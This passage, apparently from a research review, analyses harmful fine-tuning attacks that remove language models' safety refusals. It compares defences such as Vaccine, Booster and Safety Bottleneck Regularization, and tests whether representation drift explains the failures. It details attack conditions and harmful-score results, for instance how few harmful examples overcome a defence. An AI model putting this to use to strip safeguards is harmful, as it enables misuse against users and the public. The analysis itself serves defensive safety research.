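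Other settings must have had some effect too, because a Llama2-7B that had never been aligned scored 70.7 after fine-tuning on clean film reviews in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but 34.2 in the original one. Liu and colleagues used batches twice as large, which halved the number of fine-tuning steps, so the model may have kept more of its ability to answer in full sentences.

Because the harmful score starts low, almost all the harm here comes from the attack, which makes this a better test of Vaccine than the original experiment. Vaccine lowers the score by 7 points at p = 0.1 and by 26 at p = 0.2, where its advantage had almost disappeared in the original experiment. The benefit may not be reliable across set-ups, however, because *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage over SFT.

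It is less clear how much of T-Vaccine's advantage comes from choosing the right layers to perturb. As ρ rose from 1 to 6, the harmful score moved between 10.6 and 19.8 with no steady trend, and the lowest and highest scores came from neighbouring settings, ρ = 5 and ρ = 4. Liu and colleagues did not test ρ = 0, which would have shown the effect of training a few layers at a time without any perturbation. They also did not compare their selection with layers chosen purely at random.

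Like Huang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues aligned their models only with SFT and list this as a limitation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their user tasks are not the main uses of language models and suggest testing conversations and agents. Liu and colleagues add that they did not test models that handle both images and text.

### What partial success says about drift

The drift hypothesis predicts that a model trained to tolerate shifted embeddings will keep more of its refusals after fine-tuning, and in these experiments it usually did. But other explanations predict this too. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, user fine-tuning can change answers only through the attention outputs, so training a model to tolerate shifts in those outputs should offer some protection regardless of why fine-tuning removes refusals.

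It is also unclear whether Vaccine works by making drift less damaging or by making it smaller. Vaccine is meant to make a model tolerate drift, and such a model could drift as far as an SFT model and still refuse harmful requests. But Huang and colleagues found that Vaccine models also drifted less, so they may have given fewer harmful answers because fine-tuning changed them less. A test could separate the two effects by shifting the embeddings of an SFT model and a Vaccine model by the same amount before any user fine-tuning, then comparing how often each still refused.

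The comparison with random noise is evidence that the direction of a shift matters more than its length, which is a reason not to measure lost safety by distance alone. T-Vaccine's results also raise doubts about summing or averaging drift over all layers, because movement in some layers may matter much more than in others. Liu and colleagues did not measure drift, so their results cannot show whether T-Vaccine reduced it.

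The failures also have several possible explanations. At p = 0.4, almost half of the T-Vaccine model's answers were harmful. Fine-tuning may have moved the embeddings further than the model had learned to tolerate, or in directions that safety training never covered, since Vaccine calculates its perturbations from the loss on safe answers rather than from real attacks. Comparing the drift in failed runs with the perturbations used in training would help distinguish these explanations. If refusals also disappeared when the drift was small and in directions the model had trained on, the drift hypothesis would not explain the failure.

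## Rival explanations and tests of whether drift causes the harm

Harmful fine-tuning could make a model forget its safe answers, learn harmful ones, or both. Vaccine is meant to prevent forgetting. Seven months after proposing Vaccine, the same group argued in the Booster paper that learning harmful answers was the cause of broken safety alignment.

### Forgetting safe answers and relearning harmful ones

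Suppose a model refuses a harmful prompt 90% of the time, gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and does something else otherwise. If each kind of response counts as a single outcome, the alignment loss is −log 0.9 and the harmful loss is −log 0.01. Fine-tuning could change these losses in two ways.

| State of the model | Refuses | Gives a harmful answer | Alignment loss | Harmful loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
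| Before fine-tuning | 90% | 1% | 0.11 | 4.61 |
| Has forgotten refusals | 20% | 1% | 1.61 | 4.61 |
| Has also learned harmful answers | 20% | 70% | 1.61 | 0.36 |

The alignment loss is the same in the last two rows, although only the last model is dangerous.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned Llama2-7B on only harmful data and, separately, on only film reviews. Training on harmful data sharply lowered the model's loss on harmful examples, including ones it had never seen, while training on film reviews raised it slightly. They concluded that refusals fail because of training steps that follow the gradient of the harmful data, and they call these steps harmful perturbation.

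This evidence has a similar weakness to the evidence for drift. Training on harmful examples lowers the loss on those examples by design. The fall in loss on unseen examples is more informative, but it is nearly the same fact as the model giving harmful answers to new prompts. It also doesn't rule out drift, because the model can't learn new answers without changing its internal representations. As with drift, a better test would use harmless instruction datasets that weaken refusals. If the loss on harmful examples falls there too, the explanation covers more than the harmful data it was based on.

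Booster, the defence based on this idea, is also applied during safety training. It looks for weights w that solve

min_w f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)],

where f is the alignment loss and h is the harmful loss. The bracket measures how far one simulated training step of length α on harmful data would lower the harmful loss. If the step lowered it from 2.0 to 1.4 and λ were 5, the penalty would be 3. For a small step, the bracket is roughly α‖∇h(w)‖, so Booster favours weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat and training on harmful examples makes slow progress.

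Huang and colleagues compared the defences on film reviews.

| Harmful ratio p | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, SFT | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
| Harmful score, Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 55.2 |
| Harmful score, Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 |

Booster's large lead over Vaccine doesn't show that its explanation is better, because Booster also trains on harmful answers, while Vaccine uses only safe ones. With 50 harmful examples, Booster's score fell to 5.1, but with 20 it was 54.0, worse than SFT. Vaccine did slightly better than Booster on maths problems, scoring 3.7 against 6.4.

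The Booster model started fine-tuning with a relatively low harmful loss, yet it gave few harmful answers. It differed from the SFT model in how slowly that loss fell. The level of the harmful loss is therefore a poor guide to which of two models is safer, as drift was when Huang and colleagues compared aligned and never-aligned models.

They also combined the two defences, using only 500 alignment examples. Averaged over uploads of 500 to 2,500 examples, the harmful score was 62.1 for Vaccine, 45.1 for Booster and 41.2 for both together. The small extra benefit suggests the defences do not fully overlap. With 2,500 uploaded examples, however, all three scores were between 68 and 76.

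In their survey, Huang and colleagues call the rise in alignment loss "forgetting" and the fall in harmful loss "revitalization", and sort defences by which of these they address.

| Aim | Defence | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve alignment knowledge | Vaccine | Trains the model to give safe answers when its embeddings shift |
| Preserve alignment knowledge | T-Vaccine | Does the same in selected layers |
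| Preserve alignment knowledge | Lisa | Alternates between alignment data and user data during fine-tuning, while limiting how far the weights move |
| Remove harmful knowledge | RepNoise | Raises the harmful loss and pushes the embeddings of harmful data towards random noise |
| Weaken the effect of harmful knowledge | TAR | Keeps the harmful loss high after simulated harmful training |
| Weaken the effect of harmful knowledge | Booster | Makes the harmful loss fall more slowly |

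These categories describe what the designers intended, but a defence may work in another way. Huang and colleagues also list Vaccine among attempts to make harmful data untrainable, an aim closer to Booster's.

### Some refusals are easier to lose

Averages over the alignment data can hide large differences between examples. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) followed each example separately and counted it as forgotten if the model's answer changed from safe to harmful at any point they checked during fine-tuning.

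Fine-tuning on film reviews with 10% or 20% harmful data caused about twice as much forgetting as fine-tuning on clean film reviews, but the model forgot many of the same examples each time. The overlap remained when Chen and colleagues switched to maths problems or news articles. Small changes to the weights also often raised the loss more on the forgotten examples than on the others.

A prompt might lose its refusal because the refusal was fragile, even if the prompt's embedding moved no further than those of other prompts. Suppose the first token of a refusal scores 1.0 higher than the first token of a harmful answer for one prompt, and 0.3 higher for another. A shift that reduces both gaps by 0.5 makes the harmful token score higher only for the second prompt. Chen and colleagues did not measure drift, so their results can't show whether the forgotten examples moved further or started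 with a smaller gap.

Their defence divides the alignment data into vulnerable and invulnerable examples, trains more on whichever group is doing worse, and perturbs the weights rather than the embeddings. Its harmful score averaged 24.8 over four user tasks, compared with 31.3 for Vaccine, 34.5 for SFT and 34.8 for Booster. On film reviews, removing the grouping raised the score from 20.0 to 26.4, so about half of the 12.9-point improvement over SFT depended on the grouping.

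Booster's advantage over SFT disappeared in this comparison. Chen and colleagues updated all the model's weights, while Huang and colleagues used LoRA, and the training settings also differed in other ways. The ranking of these defences is too unstable to show which explanation is right.

### Harm rising while drift stays the same

A more direct test is to limit drift while a model trains on harmful data and see whether it still refuses harmful requests. Lu and colleagues did this with Llama3.1-8B by penalizing the L2 distance between its representations and those of the original safe model across all layers. They tracked the average drift per layer and the harmful score over 600 steps. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on film reviews with no penalty.

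Between steps 120 and 480, the harmful score rose from 12 to 59 while the drift stayed near 35. (The plot's caption gives step 600 as the end of this period.) The model trained on film reviews drifted further than the one trained on harmful data.

The harmful score is based on 1,000 prompts, so a rise of 47 points is far too large to be due to the choice of prompts. Lu and colleagues do not report repeated runs of this test, but a companion test gave a similar result. In it, they trained the model on 500 harmful examples while penalising the distance between its weights and their original values. The harmful score rose from 8 to 73, while the distance fell only from 0.90 to 0.88.

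Embeddings can keep moving while staying the same distance from where they started, like a point travelling around a circle. In the earlier two-dimensional example, changing the shift from (−0.1, 0.4) to (0.1, −0.4) leaves the drift unchanged but lowers the probability of a refusal from 82% to 62%.

The test is strong evidence against the claim that the amount of drift predicts the harm. It is consistent with the claim that some drift must occur when refusals fail, since drift was well above zero throughout. It is also weaker evidence about the original hypothesis than it first seems, for several reasons.

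Lu and colleagues do not say which inputs they used to measure drift. If they used each model's own training data, rather than the alignment data that Huang and colleagues used, they compared drift on film reviews with drift on harmful prompts. The larger drift on film reviews would then be weak evidence about what happened to refusals.

Averaging over layers could also hide an important change. Llama3.1-8B has 32 layers, so if drift rose by 31 in the last layer and fell by 1 in each of the others, the average would stay at 35. Measuring each layer separately would show whether this happened.

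Finally, the test did not use a Vaccine-trained model. Vaccine trains a model to tolerate drift and does not limit drift during user fine-tuning, although Lu and colleagues present it as a defence that inhibits drift. So it could fail when drift is small or succeed when drift is large. Repeating the test with a Vaccine-trained model would show whether it stays safe for longer under the same amount of drift.

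### Controlling drift at the last layer

Lu and colleagues' own defence, Safety Bottleneck Regularization, limits drift in one place. During user fine-tuning, the provider also runs a few harmful prompts, called safety anchors, through the model. A penalty keeps their final hidden states close to those in the original aligned model. The training objective is

user-data loss + λ × average of ‖h_new − h_old‖²,

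where h_new and h_old are the final hidden states of an anchor prompt in the current and original models. Lu and colleagues used eight anchors and set λ to 50.

After fine-tuning on film reviews with 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 67.8 for SFT, 61.4 for Vaccine and 5.8 for Lu and colleagues' method. Accuracy on the reviews was 94.6% for SFT and 94.2% for their method. Even a single anchor reduced the harmful score to about 6. Lu and colleagues attribute this to harmful prompts clustering in the final layer. The average squared distance from an anchor about making a bomb was 2.5 for harmful prompts and 6.8 for film reviews, so holding one harmful prompt in place may also hold others nearby.

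The comparison favours Lu and colleagues' method because, unlike Vaccine, it intervenes during every fine-tuning job. They also used Vaccine's published settings on a newer model and did not report searching for better ones. Vaccine offered little protection in this set-up, but the comparison does not show why.

The new method's success supports a narrower version of the drift hypothesis, that limiting drift can preserve refusals if the limit applies to the final hidden states of harmful prompts. When Lu and colleagues applied the penalty to an intermediate layer, the harmful score stayed above 50 (76.8 at layer 2 and 55.9 at layer 30). It fell to 5.8 only when they applied the penalty to the final layer. Holding an intermediate state in place doesn't control the answer because fine-tuning can still change every layer after it, whereas only the fixed token vectors come after the final layer.

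The earlier drift test may have failed to preserve refusals because its penalty was too weak at the final layer. It penalised changes across all layers, presumably including the last one, but with a strength of only 0.5, compared with 50 in the defence. When Lu and colleagues lowered the defence's strength to 5 or less, harmful scores remained high. The two penalties may use different scales, so these numbers are not directly comparable, but a stronger penalty in the drift test might have preserved refusals.

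T-Vaccine found that perturbing the last layers during safety training weakened the defence. This need not conflict with limiting drift at the final layer, because perturbing a layer and holding it in place have different effects. Perturbing an early layer trains all the later layers to produce a safe answer from disturbed inputs, while perturbing a layer near the end trains only the few that follow. Holding an early layer in place leaves many later layers free to change the answer, while holding the last one in place leaves none. Early layers can therefore be the best place to train tolerance and the final layer the best place to limit drift. The experiments also used different models, so the layer numbers need not correspond exactly.

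### The direction of drift

If direction matters more than distance, training that strengthens refusals could also cause large drift. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, found signs of this while studying which safety examples to mix into a customer's data. They scored each example by how much more its safe answer looked like a refusal, in the model's hidden states, than the answer the model already gave.

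They added one safety example for every 100 task examples and measured the percentage of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer from Llama3-8B-Instruct. Averaged over seven harmless tasks, the rate was 20.2% with no safety examples, 59.2% with randomly chosen BeaverTails examples and 13.7% with the highest-scoring ones. The random examples probably raised the rate because some BeaverTails answers are not refusals. Huang and colleagues aligned their original models on answers from the same dataset, so a model that stays close to its alignment data does not always refuse.

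Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on high-scoring or low-scoring safety examples and measured how far the hidden states of harmful prompts moved. The high-scoring examples generally caused more drift. Training that makes a model safer can therefore cause larger drift on harmful prompts.

Their measure was cruder than the Vaccine paper's. They projected the hidden states onto two dimensions and measured the distance between the average positions before and after training, which would be zero if half the prompts moved left and half moved right by the same amount. They also trained on safety data, so the result does not show how harmful data breaks refusals. The result still shows that we cannot treat a large drift as a warning sign unless we know what caused it or where it led.

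Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, came closer to measuring the direction that matters. They fine-tuned four aligned models on maths or programming, with no deliberately harmful data. To study refusal, they measured the distance between the average hidden states of two contrasting sets of prompts, then divided the distance after fine-tuning by the distance before it. A ratio below 1 means that the model separates the two kinds of prompt less clearly after fine-tuning.

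For example, suppose the average harmful prompt is at (0, 2) and the average harmless one is at (0, 0). If fine-tuning moves both by (3, 0), each drifts by 3, but the gap between them stays at 2, so the ratio of the new gap to the old one is 1. If fine-tuning moves only the harmful average, to (0, 1.7), the drift is 0.3 and the ratio falls to 0.85. Only the smaller drift reduces the separation that refusal may depend on.

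Across the trained models and checkpoints, changes in this ratio correlated at 0.81 with changes in refusal behaviour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.92). Six other traits, including sycophancy and power-seeking, also showed significant correlations, although some were negative. Overall distance from the original representations, by contrast, kept growing during supervised fine-tuning even when some behaviours partly recovered. Elcock and colleagues give sycophancy as their example of such a recovery, so this does not establish that refusals can recover while drift grows.

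A correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variation in refusal behaviour unexplained, and it does not show that the narrowing gap caused the change. Elcock and colleagues also did not test whether raw drift predicts refusals equally well. Comparing the two measures on models trained with different shares of harmful data would be fairer.

The gap can also rotate without changing length, so measuring its length alone would miss the change. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracks this rotation by measuring the angle between the refusal direction before and during fine-tuning, and adds a penalty to keep the direction stable. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes two further possibilities. Harmful prompts may move away from the region of a layer's hidden states associated with refusal, or the region itself may change. In the second case, the model could stop refusing a prompt whose embedding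 in that layer had hardly moved.
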